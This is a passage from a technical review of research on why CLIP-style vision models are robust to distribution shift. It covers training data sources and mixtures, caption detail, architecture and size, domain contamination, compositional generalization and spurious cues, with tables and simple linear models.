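| LAION | Web pages | 15 million | ImageNet-R |
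| Conceptual Captions | Web pages | 12 million | ImageNet-R |
| RedCaps | 350 Reddit forums | 12 million | ObjectNet |
| Shutterstock | Stock photographs | 15 million | ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch |
| WIT | Wikipedia | 5 million | – |

All six sources gave almost the same line on ImageNetV2, but the lines differed on the other shifts, and no source was best on all of them. Wikipedia's carefully edited image-text pairs did not generally beat those from lightly filtered web pages. It therefore makes little sense to call a dataset robust without naming the distribution shift.

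Nguyen and colleagues tested whether a mixture of two sources would combine whatever strengths each had. They trained on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION, keeping the total at 15 million, and the resulting line fell between the lines for the two sources. The line did not move when they trained on all 30 million pairs, which included everything either single-source model had seen. As they changed the proportions, it moved smoothly from one source's line to the other's. They saw the same pattern with other mixtures, and with ordinary classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10.

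Averaging the outputs of two models, each trained on one source, also gave results on the mixture's line. A developer can therefore estimate the robustness of a planned mixture without training on it. The result also suggests that learning both sources together did not make the network more robust.

These results show that adding sources doesn't always make a model more robust. A mixture of YFCC and LAION is more diverse than LAION alone by any simple count, and with 30 million pairs it is also twice as large, but a model trained on it has lower effective robustness on ImageNet-R. Fang's phrase "more diverse training distribution" therefore needs qualifying, because robustness seems to depend on what share of the training data is useful for the particular shift, and adding a less useful source lowers that share. The experiments don't show whether useful data teach a model to generalize or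 simply contain images like those in the test.

A mixture can still be the sensible choice for a developer who doesn't know which shift a model will face. Suppose source A gives 10 points of effective robustness on sketches and none on household objects, source B does the reverse, and an even mixture gives 5 on each. One of the sources beats the mixture on each shift, but the mixture's worst result is 5 points, while each source's worst is zero. The larger mixture may also be more accurate overall.

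### Why a mixture falls in between

Nguyen and colleagues also offer a mathematical account, which extends the Gaussian one from Miller's group. There are again two classes, $y = \pm 1$. Each data source has a direction $v$ that separates them, so that an input is $yv$ plus random noise. The training source has direction $v$, and the two test sources have directions $v_{\text{ID}}$ and $v_{\text{OOD}}$ and signal-to-noise ratios $s_{\text{ID}}$ and $s_{\text{OOD}}$. Training gives a linear classifier whose weights are $v$ plus some random error. With many dimensions and a proportionate number of examples, its accuracies approach

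$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}} = \Phi\big(k\, s_{\text{ID}} \cos(v_{\text{ID}}, v)\big), \qquad \mathrm{acc}_{\text{OOD}} = \Phi\big(k\, s_{\text{OOD}} \cos(v_{\text{OOD}}, v)\big).$$

The number $k$ collects everything that makes the classifier better or worse in general: the number of examples per dimension, the noise in the training data, and the randomness of the training algorithm. Taking the probit of both accuracies and dividing removes $k$:

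$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) = \frac{s_{\text{OOD}} \cos(v_{\text{OOD}}, v)}{s_{\text{ID}} \cos(v_{\text{ID}}, v)}\; \Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}}).$$

Adding examples or improving the algorithm changes $k$, which moves the classifier along the line. The slope of the line depends on $v$, the direction of the training source. The account from Miller's group could not describe the effect of changing the training source, because its slope depended only on the two test distributions.

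Now combine sources A and B, with a share $w$ of the examples from A. The average direction is $\bar v = w v_A + (1-w) v_B$. With $u_{\text{ID}}$ and $u_{\text{OOD}}$ for the test directions scaled to length 1, the length of $\bar v$ cancels and the slope becomes

$$\frac{s_{\text{OOD}}}{s_{\text{ID}}} \cdot \frac{w\,(u_{\text{OOD}} \cdot v_A) + (1-w)\,(u_{\text{OOD}} \cdot v_B)}{w\,(u_{\text{ID}} \cdot v_A) + (1-w)\,(u_{\text{ID}} \cdot v_B)}.$$

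The numerator and the denominator are each an average over the two sources. For example, if the fraction is 6/10 for source A and 9/10 for source B, an even mixture gives 7.5/10. The mixture's slope must lie between the slopes of A and B as long as both sources point at least roughly toward the ID test direction.

A linear classifier has only one direction, so it has to compromise between the sources. A deep network could in principle learn separate features for photographs and drawings without losing anything. The experiments suggest that a ResNet-50 compromises anyway, at least when trained on 15 to 30 million pairs. A larger network might compromise less, but the main experiments used only one size. Nguyen and colleagues expect their results to hold at larger scales because, in earlier work, effective robustness did not depend on model size or the amount of data. That assumption is open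 to question because Li's group found that larger vision encoders were more accurate on shifted data at equal ImageNet accuracy.

The same model suggests that removing data can help. LAION's creators used CLIP to score how well each image matched its text and discarded pairs with a similarity below 0.3. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, in their setting, filtering with a more robust model raises the slope, but not above the filtering model's own slope. They have not shown that this is why LAION works well.

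### Architecture, size and categories

Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, dispute the claim that factors other than data matter little. They object that Fang's group drew conclusions about accurate models from inaccurate ones. To make training more accurate models practical, they reduced the task to 100 ImageNet categories and assembled JANuS, a training set of images from ImageNet, OpenImages, LAION and YFCC with both labels and captions. They then varied the loss, the network and the amount of data separately.

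They agree with Fang's group that the loss does not explain CLIP's robustness. A ResNet-50 trained on captions was never more robust than one trained on labels, and at the larger data scales it was less robust. The model trained on labels, using 2.4 million images, did about as well under shift on these 100 categories as OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50, which was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs.

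Their results for ResNet-50 also support a strong effect of the data source, although they mostly report average OOD accuracy and not effective robustness:

| Training data | Images, approx. | ID accuracy | Average OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 100 categories | 120,000 | 87.0% | 42.4% |
| The same plus OpenImages | 240,000 | 90.4% | 51.1% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 categories | 1.2 million | 95.6% | 50.5% |
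| JANuS | 1.2 million | 90.8% | 65.5% |
| JANuS plus more YFCC images | 2.4 million | 92.7% | 70.2% |
| Full ImageNet, then 1,000 categories | 12 million | 93.9% | 53.8% |

When both were trained on 1.2 million images, the JANuS model was 5 points less accurate than the ImageNet model on the in-distribution test but 15 points more accurate under shift. Training on ten times as many ImageNet images didn't close the gap. JANuS contains many more pictures of the 100 test categories, but if that were the whole explanation, the JANuS model should also have been more accurate on the in-distribution test.

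The disagreement is about architecture and size. Feuer and colleagues trained three vision transformers on the same 100-category ImageNet set. DeiT-S had an ID accuracy of 75.6% and scored 16.4% on sketches. GC-ViT-S, which uses a different attention mechanism, had 80.3% and 37.8%. The linear trend between ID accuracy and accuracy under shift can hardly explain a 21-point gain on sketches from a gain of less than 5 points in ID accuracy. On ImageNet-A, however, the advantage was less than 1 point. They say that newer architectures no longer follow the old linear trend on every shift, even with the training data held fixed. If so, earlier studies concluded that only data matters partly because of the architectures they tested.

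Feuer's group has weaker evidence on size. In their controlled experiments, larger ResNets had higher average OOD accuracy, but the benefit was limited when data were scarce and could reverse with about 120,000 images or fewer. They also surveyed 650 published models. The 100 most robust included 13 (3%) of the 438 models with fewer than 50 million parameters and 54 (63%) of the 86 with more than 100 million. But the large models also tend to be newer and to have more training data, and the ranking uses average OOD accuracy, not effective robustness.

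Feuer and colleagues also list image resolution and the choice of test categories among the things that affect robustness. A CLIP-style ResNet-50 trained on YFCC-15M scored 74% on 100 varied categories, 32% on all 1,000, and 9% on 100 dog breeds. Captions often say that a picture shows a dog but rarely give the breed. In the survey, image-text models were more robust than ordinary classifiers on the 100 varied categories, but with fewer than 400 million training images they had no reliable advantage on the 1,000 categories or the dog breeds. Part of CLIP's apparent strength may therefore come from tests whose categories are easy to tell apart in words.

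### Captions that describe the picture

Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, dispute Fang's conclusion about language, arguing that captions and the contrastive loss do add robustness if the captions are detailed enough. Their example is a classifier that has to recognize cows when nearly all the training photographs show cows on grass. Because cows vary in shape and color while grass looks much the same everywhere, a classifier trained on labels learns to rely on the grass. CLIP has to match each photograph with its own caption, which includes telling one cow from another, so it learns features of the cows themselves.

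In the mathematical version, the label is $y = \pm 1$. The intended feature $z_{\text{core}}$ has mean $y$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and the spurious cue $z_{\text{spu}}$ has mean $a$ and hardly varies. In training, $a$ equals $y$ with probability $p$, which is close to 1. In the shifted data, $a$ is random. A linear classifier trained on labels then gets at most two thirds of the shifted examples right, and at most one third of those where the cue is misleading. A linear version of CLIP compares the two classes with a score proportional to

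$$(1+\sigma^2)\, z_{\text{core}} + (2p-1)\, z_{\text{spu}}.$$

With $\sigma = 1$ and $p$ near 1, the intended feature has a weight of 2 and the cue a weight of 1. If the cue is misleading, the score for an example with $y = 1$ has mean $2 - 1 = 1$ and standard deviation 2, so accuracy is $\Phi(0.5)$, or 69%. If the cue is correct, the mean is 3 and accuracy is $\Phi(1.5)$, or 93%. The average is 81%, close to the 84% that the best possible classifier would reach.

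That calculation assumes the captions describe each cow. If they only say "cow", the variation among cows no longer adds to the weight on the intended feature, and that weight falls from 2 to 1. The two weights then cancel when the cue is misleading, and accuracy on those examples drops to 50%. Describing the grass in more detail makes almost no difference.

Captions can also help a model learn about one category from pictures of another. If every picture labelled "tree" shows green leaves, a classifier may learn that trees are green. A photograph of a wolf beside a bare tree wouldn't correct this if it were labelled only "wolf", but with a caption that mentions the tree, it becomes a distinguishing example, because it shows a tree without the green. Even in this theory, captions don't replace varied data, since the training set still has to include a photograph of a bare tree.

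The experiments accompanying the theory are small. In one, the task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 when the background color matched the group in 99.5% of training images. CLIP-style training beat ordinary classification under shift when the simulated captions identified the exact digit, but it lost much of its robustness when they didn't. On real captioned photographs, Xue and colleagues mostly trained a small network on top of frozen, pretrained encoders. The CLIP-style models had higher effective robustness but lower ID accuracy, so their OOD accuracy was about the same as that of models trained on labels. Reducing the captions to labels made the CLIP-style models less robust.

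Frozen encoders carry over what they learned from their own training data, so this is weaker evidence about the effect of captions than Fang's experiment, where the networks started from scratch. But the two findings may be compatible. Fang's group tested the captions people write on Flickr, and a title like "A Phone Call at Night" gives very little information about what a payphone looks like. Full descriptions could still improve robustness even though such captions didn't. A direct test would train a large model from scratch on the same images, once with sparse captions and once with detailed ones, but nobody in this exchange did that.

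### Training methods compared on one network

The most recent challenge concerns how a network learns from images alone. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to make pictures of 100 ImageNet categories under 14 shifts, such as snow, fog, cartoon style and pencil sketch, each applied in steps of increasing strength. Since the pictures are generated, these are not natural shifts. Each model's score is the number of errors a shift added, divided by the number it added for AlexNet, so lower is better.

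Most of their comparison of training methods used one architecture, ViT-B/16:

| Training | Data | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | ImageNet | 0.93 |
| Labels | Full ImageNet, then standard ImageNet | 0.72 |
| MAE | ImageNet | 0.73 |
| MoCo v3 | ImageNet | 0.67 |
| DINO | ImageNet | 0.64 |
| Labels, with the DeiT-3 recipe | ImageNet | 0.61 |

MAE, MoCo v3 and DINO learn from unlabelled images and were then trained further for classification. MoCo v3 and DINO reached lower relative errors than the ordinary ViT trained with labels on the full ImageNet collection. Dünkel and colleagues conclude that self-supervised training improves robustness more than additional labelled data do. The DeiT-3 result in the last row weakens this conclusion, because DeiT-3 also learns from labels and did better than all three self-supervised models with the same architecture and dataset. The ordinary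 ViT seems to be an unusually weak baseline, and its accuracy before any shift was also lower, at 87% compared with 91–92% for DeiT-3 and the self-supervised models. The comparison shows that training method can matter a good deal when the network and images are held fixed, but not how much of the difference is effective robustness.

For model size, they did adjust for ID accuracy. Larger DeiT-3 models generally had lower relative errors, with 0.75 for the small version and 0.57 for the large one. But after the adjustment, having more parameters was no longer associated with better results, and they attribute the larger models' gain to higher ID accuracy.

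Their full results also include models trained on much larger collections. Zero-shot CLIP with a ViT-B/16 encoder scored 0.23, and a version fine-tuned on ImageNet scored 0.48, in line with what Radford's group found when they fitted CLIP to ImageNet labels. DINOv2, which was trained without captions, scored 0.52 in its base size and 0.35 in its large size. The best model trained only on ImageNet, a much larger network than the base DINOv2, scored 0.54. So a large, well-chosen set of images seems able to produce this kind of robustness without any text, as Fang's YFCC experiment suggested on a smaller scale. But the benchmark may overstate the robustness of both CLIP and DINOv2. Dünkel's group used those two models to decide which generated pictures still showed the right object, and so may have discarded pictures that are hard for these models.

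## Whether diverse data teaches generalization or only covers the test

The experiments by Fang's and Nguyen's groups show that the source of the training images strongly affects CLIP's robustness, but they don't show how. CLIP might recognize a test sketch of a dog because its training set contained that sketch or a near copy. The training set might instead have contained no near copy but millions of other sketches, which would make sketches an ordinary part of CLIP's training distribution. Or CLIP might have seen hardly any sketches and learned from photographs, paintings and cartoons what a dog looks like in any style.

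These explanations predict different results on data that nobody anticipated. If CLIP relies on near-copies, it should do badly on newly made sketches. If it relies on having seen the domain, it should handle new sketches but not a new style, and developers would have to collect examples of every style in advance. Variety helps with a domain missing from the training set only if varied data teach features that carry over to it. Researchers have tested all three explanations by training CLIP from scratch on controlled sets of images and comparing accuracy.

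### Near-copies of test images

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, searched LAION-400M for images resembling those in the usual test sets. They measured resemblance by the cosine similarity between two images' CLIP embeddings, which is 1 for identical images. LAION contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images, while ImageNet's own training set contained near-duplicates of 0.04%. CLIP classified up to 69% of test sketches correctly when LAION contained a near-duplicate, but only 35% when the closest match had a similarity of 0.38.

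This correlation alone doesn't show that copies cause the high accuracy. A typical drawing of a common object is probably easier to recognize and also more likely to have a lookalike on the web. The researchers therefore removed the lookalikes and retrained. For each test image $t$, they found its closest match among the ImageNet training images $z$:

$$m(t) = \max_{z\,\in\,\text{ImageNet}} s(t, z).$$

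They started from LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without redundant images, and deleted every image $x$ with $s(t,x) > m(t)$ for any test image $t$. No remaining LAION image was closer to a test sketch than that sketch's closest match in ImageNet. They also added the ImageNet training images so that both collections had the same closest matches.

| Images removed from LAION-200M plus ImageNet | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
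|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| 8.3 million close to ImageNet-Sketch | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| 5.7 million close to ImageNet-R | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| 12.4 million close to any of six test sets | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

Removing training images similar to the test images lowered accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by about 5 points, so those images did help. But the trend line for ordinary ImageNet models predicts only about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch for a model with 68.3% on ImageNet. Effective robustness, the accuracy above that prediction, fell from about 36 points to about 31. On the test sets made of photographs, removing similar images changed accuracy by less than 1% in relative terms. Similar images therefore can't explain most of CLIP's advantage.

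Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that the scale and diversity of CLIP's training data help it learn more general features. They also noted that their test was incomplete because they had not tried to remove every sketch from the training data. They couldn't say exactly what counts as a sketch. For example, a tattoo or a small drawing on a photographed mug might or might not qualify.

### Removing the whole domain

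Domain contamination occurs when the training data includes the domain that a test was meant to hold out. A training set can contain millions of sketches even if it has no copies of the test sketches. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) sorts LAION-200M into photographs and renditions to remove this contamination.

One researcher labelled 19,000 randomly chosen LAION images by hand. Images with fine, realistic texture counted as natural, those with flat or simplified texture as renditions, and mixed or unclear cases went into a third group. The team then trained classifiers on most of these labels and set the thresholds high enough that 98% of the validation images each classifier accepted belonged to the right group. These thresholds excluded most of LAION but left two fairly clean datasets, LAION-Natural with 57 million images and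 LAION-Rendition with 16 million.

They trained CLIP on LAION-Natural and on other datasets of the same size. The table gives average accuracy on five test sets of photographs and seven of renditions.

| Training set of 57 million pairs | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 36.88% | 21.98% |
| The same, with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 37.28% | 40.48% |
| The same, with 16 million images replaced by renditions | 36.92% | 41.46% |
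| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.62% | 40.66% |

Replacing 13 million training photographs with renditions nearly doubled accuracy on renditions and barely changed accuracy on photographs. The usual test sets understate the gain on renditions because some of them contain photographs. After the researchers removed images from the wrong domain, accuracy on renditions was 17.81% for the model trained only on photographs and 40.78% for the model trained with 13 million renditions.

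More photographs did not make up for the missing renditions. The team compared natural-only models with models trained on equally large random samples of LAION, at sizes from 4 million to 57 million images. On most of the cleaned rendition sets, the natural-only models reached about 40% of the other models' accuracy, and this ratio stayed much the same at every size. This suggests that a larger dataset of the same kind won't close the gap, although both kinds of model may still have improved with more data.

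Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran their new classifiers on the most heavily pruned dataset from the earlier pruning experiment and found at least 11 million renditions still in it. By the strict count, renditions made up 6.4% of the images after pruning, compared with 7.9% before. Pruning had removed the closest lookalikes but left most of the domain in place, so it is not surprising that accuracy on sketches largely held. The experiment is still evidence against near-copies as the explanation for CLIP's accuracy on sketches, but it no longer shows that CLIP can recognize sketches without training on renditions.

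Natural-only models kept their effective robustness on three shifts between kinds of photograph (ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet), where they lay as far above the ImageNet line as models trained on all of LAION. Drawings and paintings in the training set therefore can't be the reason for CLIP's robustness to unusual photographs. But the experiment doesn't show that this robustness comes from general features. Web photographs may already include the odd angles and cluttered rooms that make ObjectNet hard, and the team did not try to filter those out. Doing so would be difficult, since it is unclear what domain the images in ImageNet-A form.

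Another experiment gives some evidence that features carry over from photographs to renditions. The researchers fixed the number of photographs and gradually added renditions. Models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on the rendition tests. Models seem to learn a good deal about what objects look like from photographs, and a modest number of renditions then lets them apply it to other renditions. But adding a few renditions helped more than adding a much larger number of photographs.

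The study did not control which objects appear in each dataset, so LAION-Rendition may contain more pictures of some tested categories. A more important limit is that it groups sketches, paintings, clip art and other styles together as "renditions." When accuracy on sketches rises after adding renditions, the cause could be the added sketches or the added clip art and paintings. Separating these effects requires leaving out one style at a time.

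### Holding out one style at a time

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment on a smaller scale. They started with ImageNet-Captions, which is almost entirely photographs, and added images from DomainNet, which covers 345 categories in six styles: photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and "quickdraw" doodles. They used the same ResNet-50 encoder and training procedure throughout and kept the datasets at comparable sizes by removing some images whenever they added others.

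For each style, they tested the model on 15 categories, including lion, banana and tractor, but let it choose among all 345. The table shows balanced accuracy, which gives each category equal weight, averaged over three training runs. The last column, calculated from the other three, shows how much of the accuracy gap between the photograph-only model and the fully trained one closed with training on the other styles.

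| Test style | Photographs only | Plus the four other styles | Plus the test style as well | Share of gap covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketch | 19.5% | 30.1% | 44.3% | 43% |
| Clip art | 20.3% | 27.4% | 36.6% | 44% |
| Infographic | 11.8% | 13.6% | 18.8% | 26% |
| Quickdraw | 0.8% | 4.8% | 51.5% | 8% |
| Painting | 34.1% | 33.8% | 41.8% | None |

Varied data can teach a model something that carries over to a style it hasn't seen. For sketches and clip art, the gain was a little under half of what the model could have gained from examples of that style. The gain was smaller for infographics, close to zero for quickdraw, and zero for paintings. These figures come from only 15 categories and modest datasets, so the exact shares are only approximate, but the differences between styles are large.

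Generalization to a new style seems to depend on how much it has in common with the training styles. When Kempf's group added styles one by one, clip art and paintings improved accuracy on sketches the most, while infographics and doodles had little effect or slightly reduced it. Adding sketches was most useful for clip art. Paintings often have about as much detail as photographs, which may be why the photograph-only model already did best on them and adding other styles didn't help.

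The ability to recognize doodles of some categories can carry over very poorly to others. In one set of runs, the model saw doodles of 330 categories during training and classified doodles of those categories correctly 50.7% of the time. Its accuracy was only 1.7% on doodles of another 15 categories, such as lions, which it had learned from photographs, paintings and sketches but never from doodles.

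The group first suspected the captions, half of which named the style. Training CLIP on captions that never mentioned the style brought its final representations of doodles closer to those of other styles, but accuracy on the unseen categories fell further, to 0.7%. Doodles also activated a more distinct set of neurons than other styles did. Kempf and colleagues conclude that generalization needs shared intermediate features, not just similar final representations. The evidence fits this conclusion, but it comes mainly from comparing one style where generalization failed with several where it did not. The group did not test whether making the network share more features improved accuracy.

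Variety also helps ordinary classifiers trained on labels. When the group added the other styles, the classifiers' accuracy rose from 15.0% to 27.4% on sketches and from 17.6% to 30.8% on clip art. CLIP was usually somewhat more accurate but showed the same pattern. This agrees with Fang's finding that the images matter more than the captions or the loss.

### Partial exposure to a style

In the experiments by Kempf's group, models that had seen some sketches often did slightly worse on new sketches than models that had seen none, though one would expect them to do better. With all the other styles in the training set, adding sketches of the 330 untested categories lowered accuracy on sketches of the 15 tested ones from 30.1% to 28.1%. With photographs as the only other data, accuracy fell from 19.5% to 19.2%.

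The first drop is somewhat larger than the spread between training runs, while the second is well within it. A better-controlled comparison shows that the choice of sketches matters a great deal. Replacing the sketches of the 330 categories with sketches of objects that were not among the 345 possible answers raised accuracy on the tested categories to 36.9%, closing about 70% of the gap between the photograph-only model and the fully trained one.

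The likely cause is a spurious cue. If the training sketches show 330 of the 345 categories but never a lion, the drawing style is evidence that the answer isn't "lion". A model can reduce its training error by learning this, but it will then misclassify sketches of lions. A model trained on sketches of objects outside the 345 categories learns to read line drawings without favoring some answers over others. Accuracy mostly rose as the group gradually reduced the overlap between the sketched categories and the possible answers. Classifiers trained on labels had the same weakness. Their accuracy fell from 27.4% to 22.2% with the partial set of sketches but reached 30.1% with the replacement set.

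This effect may be weaker in web data. When Kempf's group used CC12M as the base dataset, with around 10 million image-text pairs, partial exposure raised accuracy slightly, from 51.2% to 51.7% on sketches and from 46.1% to 48.7% on clip art. They attribute this exception to the sketches and clip art already in CC12M. A model trained on a few sketches of nearly every category would be less likely to rule out a category because an image is a sketch.

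The 36.9% result also suggests another interpretation of the pruning experiment. Removing the images most similar to ImageNet-Sketch left many other drawings in LAION, so CLIP might have learned about dogs from photographs and about line drawing from sketches of other things, then combined the two. Kempf and colleagues propose this but say it needs further analysis. The pruned set may also have kept many sketches of the tested categories that looked different from the test images, in which case CLIP would have relied less on combining the two.

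### How many combinations a model needs to see

Recognizing a sketched lion after training on photographed lions and sketched cats is an example of compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) studied it in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* with simple images whose combinations they could count exactly. Each image has two labelled attributes, such as shape and color, with $n$ possible values each. The training set contains only $k$ combinations for each value, and the test uses the remaining $n(n-k)$. With four shapes, four colors and $k = 2$, the model trains on 8 of the 16 combinations and has to name both shape and color in the other 8.

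This design separates the number of images from their variety, which isn't possible with web datasets. In one setting, a ResNet-50 was trained with three values per attribute and one combination for each value. Even with up to four times as many images of the same combinations, its accuracy was 60–80 points lower on new combinations than on familiar ones. Adding combinations helped much more, even with the number of images fixed. Poor model selection probably doesn't explain these failures, since the researchers picked the best checkpoint using the test set itself, which should raise the measured accuracy.

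The model needed to train on a large share of the combinations. When training included less than about 10% of them, it did no better than chance on the rest. With 25–75%, it reached 60–80% accuracy, and above 75% it exceeded 90% on most of the datasets. At that level, the training data includes most of what the test could contain, so teaching a general rule differs little from covering the test.

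In principle, far fewer combinations could be enough. Suppose the network represents an image by adding one vector for its color and another for its shape:

$$f(\text{red square}) = u_{\text{red}} + v_{\text{square}}.$$

It then follows that

$$f(\text{blue circle}) = f(\text{blue square}) + f(\text{red circle}) - f(\text{red square}),$$

so three familiar combinations determine where the representation of an unseen one must lie. Uselis and colleagues prove that, with a representation of this kind and sufficiently independent vectors, two combinations per value are enough for a linear classifier to get all the others right. The difficulty is that their networks developed such a representation only after training on most of the combinations.

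A large pretrained model might already have learned it from other data. With this method and two combinations per value, CLIP and DINOv2 exceeded 90% on some attributes. CLIP did best on color and DINOv2 on shape. Neither generalized perfectly, and both improved when the new classifier trained on more combinations. Pretraining therefore reduces the need for varied data on a new task but does not remove it. Even in LAION-400M, many plausible pairs such as "melted apple" occur rarely or never.

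*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) tests CLIP on real photographs, using only combinations of concepts that appear in standard benchmarks but not in the pretraining data. As the title indicates, how often the individual concepts occur in pretraining predicts how well CLIP handles them in new combinations. Like the other experiments, this suggests that CLIP can combine familiar concepts, but does so better when it has seen more examples of them.

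### Tests outside the range of web data

The strongest case for real generalization in recent models comes from images that are unlikely to be on the web. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that older tests with blur, noise or compression no longer measure generalization, because web collections are full of blurred and compressed pictures. They designed six artificial distortions to replace those tests. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of small unrelated photographs, another cuts it into bent vertical lines, and others cover the object with stickers or geometric shapes.

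They tested 58 vision models on 16 broad categories and compared them with 19 people, who classified images in a laboratory after viewing each for 2.5 seconds. In earlier studies of this kind, people had clearly outperformed models. In this one, the best models roughly matched the best person on three of the distortions and did much better on the stickers, the geometric shapes and a checkerboard of light and dark squares. If the distortions really are new to these models, something the models learned from other images helped them classify the distorted ones.

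Fine-tuning gives an estimate of how much the models lose by not having seen the distortions, which the comparison with people doesn't measure. The researchers fine-tuned one large CLIP-based model on distorted images, and its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on the mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on the stickers. So the model had generalized to the new distortions before fine-tuning but gained a great deal from direct exposure, much as Kempf's models did with sketches. The fine-tuned model probably relied partly on cues specific to the distortions, so its scores may overstate what general object recognition could achieve. *LAION-C* also suggests that even without fine-tuning, models use background pixels and other cues that people don't.

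It is hard to decide which images count as unseen for a model trained on much of the web. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) proposes sorting test images by how closely the pretrained model matches them to the text for the correct category. The closeness of this match predicts correct classification better than the images' similarity to the training set does. But a model that matches an image to the right text can already classify it, or nearly can, which makes the prediction less surprising. The measure is more useful for finding difficult images than for explaining why some are easy.

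*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) fine-tunes CLIP on ImageNet and then tests it on datasets at different distances from ImageNet. The fine-tuned model lost more accuracy on the more distant datasets. The paper considers this consistent with domain contamination, since CLIP may have learned those domains in pretraining and lost that knowledge when it was fine-tuned on photographs alone. Another possible explanation is that any narrow fine-tuning reduces accuracy more on distant datasets, even without contamination.

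### What a larger encoder might add

None of the experiments that removed or added domains tested model size. Both studies that filtered LAION trained only ViT-B/32, a fairly small vision transformer. Kempf's group repeated some of their experiments with two small transformers in place of ResNet-50, and variety again helped. Adding the other styles raised accuracy on sketches from 19.6% to 31.8% with ResNet-50, from 11.3% to 15.2% with Swin-T and from 5.9% to 8.2% with ViT-S/32. These encoders differ in architecture and overall accuracy, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

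A larger encoder might benefit more from the same mixture of styles, just as the larger vision encoders in *Scaling (Down) CLIP* benefited more from large datasets. It might have the capacity to treat doodles and photographs separately, which would not help it recognize a doodle of a lion if it had seen none in training, or it might find features the two share. Testing this would mean training encoders of several sizes on LAION-Natural, or on Kempf's mixtures, and comparing their accuracy on the missing domain at equal ImageNet accuracy.

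## Shifts on which higher ordinary accuracy goes with lower accuracy

On most of the shifts discussed so far, models with higher ID accuracy also have higher OOD accuracy. The trend can reverse if a spurious cue that helped in training points to the wrong answer under the shift. The more a classifier relies on water to tell sea turtles from tortoises, for example, the worse it will do on photographs of sea turtles on beaches and tortoises in the surf.

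### A cue that changes sign

A small example shows how steep the reversal can be. There are two equally common classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and each input consists of an intended feature and a cue:

$$z_{\text{int}} = y + \epsilon_1, \qquad z_{\text{cue}} = 1.5\,s\,y + \epsilon_2.$$

The noise terms $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ are independent and have a standard deviation of 1. In the training data and the ID test, $s = +1$, so the cue is a better guide to the class than the intended feature is. Under the shift, $s = -1$. A linear classifier with weight $a$ on the intended feature and $b$ on the cue answers with the sign of $a z_{\text{int}} + b z_{\text{cue}}$, and its accuracy is

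$$\mathrm{acc} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{a + 1.5\,s\,b}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}\right).$$

| Weight on intended feature | Weight on cue | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 84% | 84% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 91% | 73% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 94% | 59% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 96% | 24% |
| 0 | 1 | 93% | 7% |

The classifier with weights 1 and 1.5 has the highest ID accuracy that any classifier can reach on these data. Someone choosing among the five by ID accuracy would pick it, but under the shift it would do much worse than guessing. Increasing the cue's weight from 0.5 to 1.5 raises ID accuracy by only about 2 points but lowers OOD accuracy by 34 points.

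Unlike the random shift in the Gaussian account from Miller's group, this one works directly against a feature that training favors.

Even if the cue stopped carrying information instead of reversing, with a mean of 0 for both classes, the classifier with the best ID accuracy would score 71%, below the 84% of a classifier that uses only the intended feature. It would score higher than that classifier only if the cue kept more than about 36% of its original strength.

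### More of the same data, or different data

Suppose each input also contains 998 numbers of pure noise, and a classifier sets its weights by averaging $yx$ over the training examples. With 100 examples, it typically scores about 81% ID and 37% OOD. With 1,000 examples it scores 94% and 27%, and with 10,000, 96% and 25%. More examples shrink the weights on the noise, but they also make the weight on the cue reflect its usefulness in training more precisely.

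A larger model that fits the training distribution better approaches the same 96% and 24%. It could still do better under the shift than a model too small to use both features, which would do best in training by using the cue alone and would then score 7% under the shift. But fitting this distribution more closely never favors the classifier that scores 84% on both tests.

If the cue's sign is random in the training data, the cue carries no information about the class, and the best classifier ignores it. The next table shows what happens to a linear classifier fitted by least squares when the sign is random in only some of the training examples.

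| Training examples with a random cue | Accuracy, usual cue | Accuracy, reversed cue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 24% |
| 20% | 95% | 50% |
| 50% | 91% | 71% |
| All | 84% | 84% |

The first 20% barely lowers ordinary accuracy and doubles accuracy under the reversal. Reaching 84% means losing 12 points on ordinary data, because the cue is informative there.

Experiments with artificial cues mostly show the same pattern. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a simulation in which shape determines the class, and color matches the class with probability $p$ in training but only $1-p$ in the test. When $p$ reached 0.98, an ordinarily trained classifier had close to 99% accuracy in training and 14% OOD. A classifier given only the shape stayed near 85% on both. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added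 cues to clinical data. When the cue was extremely strong and then flipped, ordinarily trained models did worse than chance. Models trained with methods designed for such shifts did better, but still poorly compared with a model trained without the cue.

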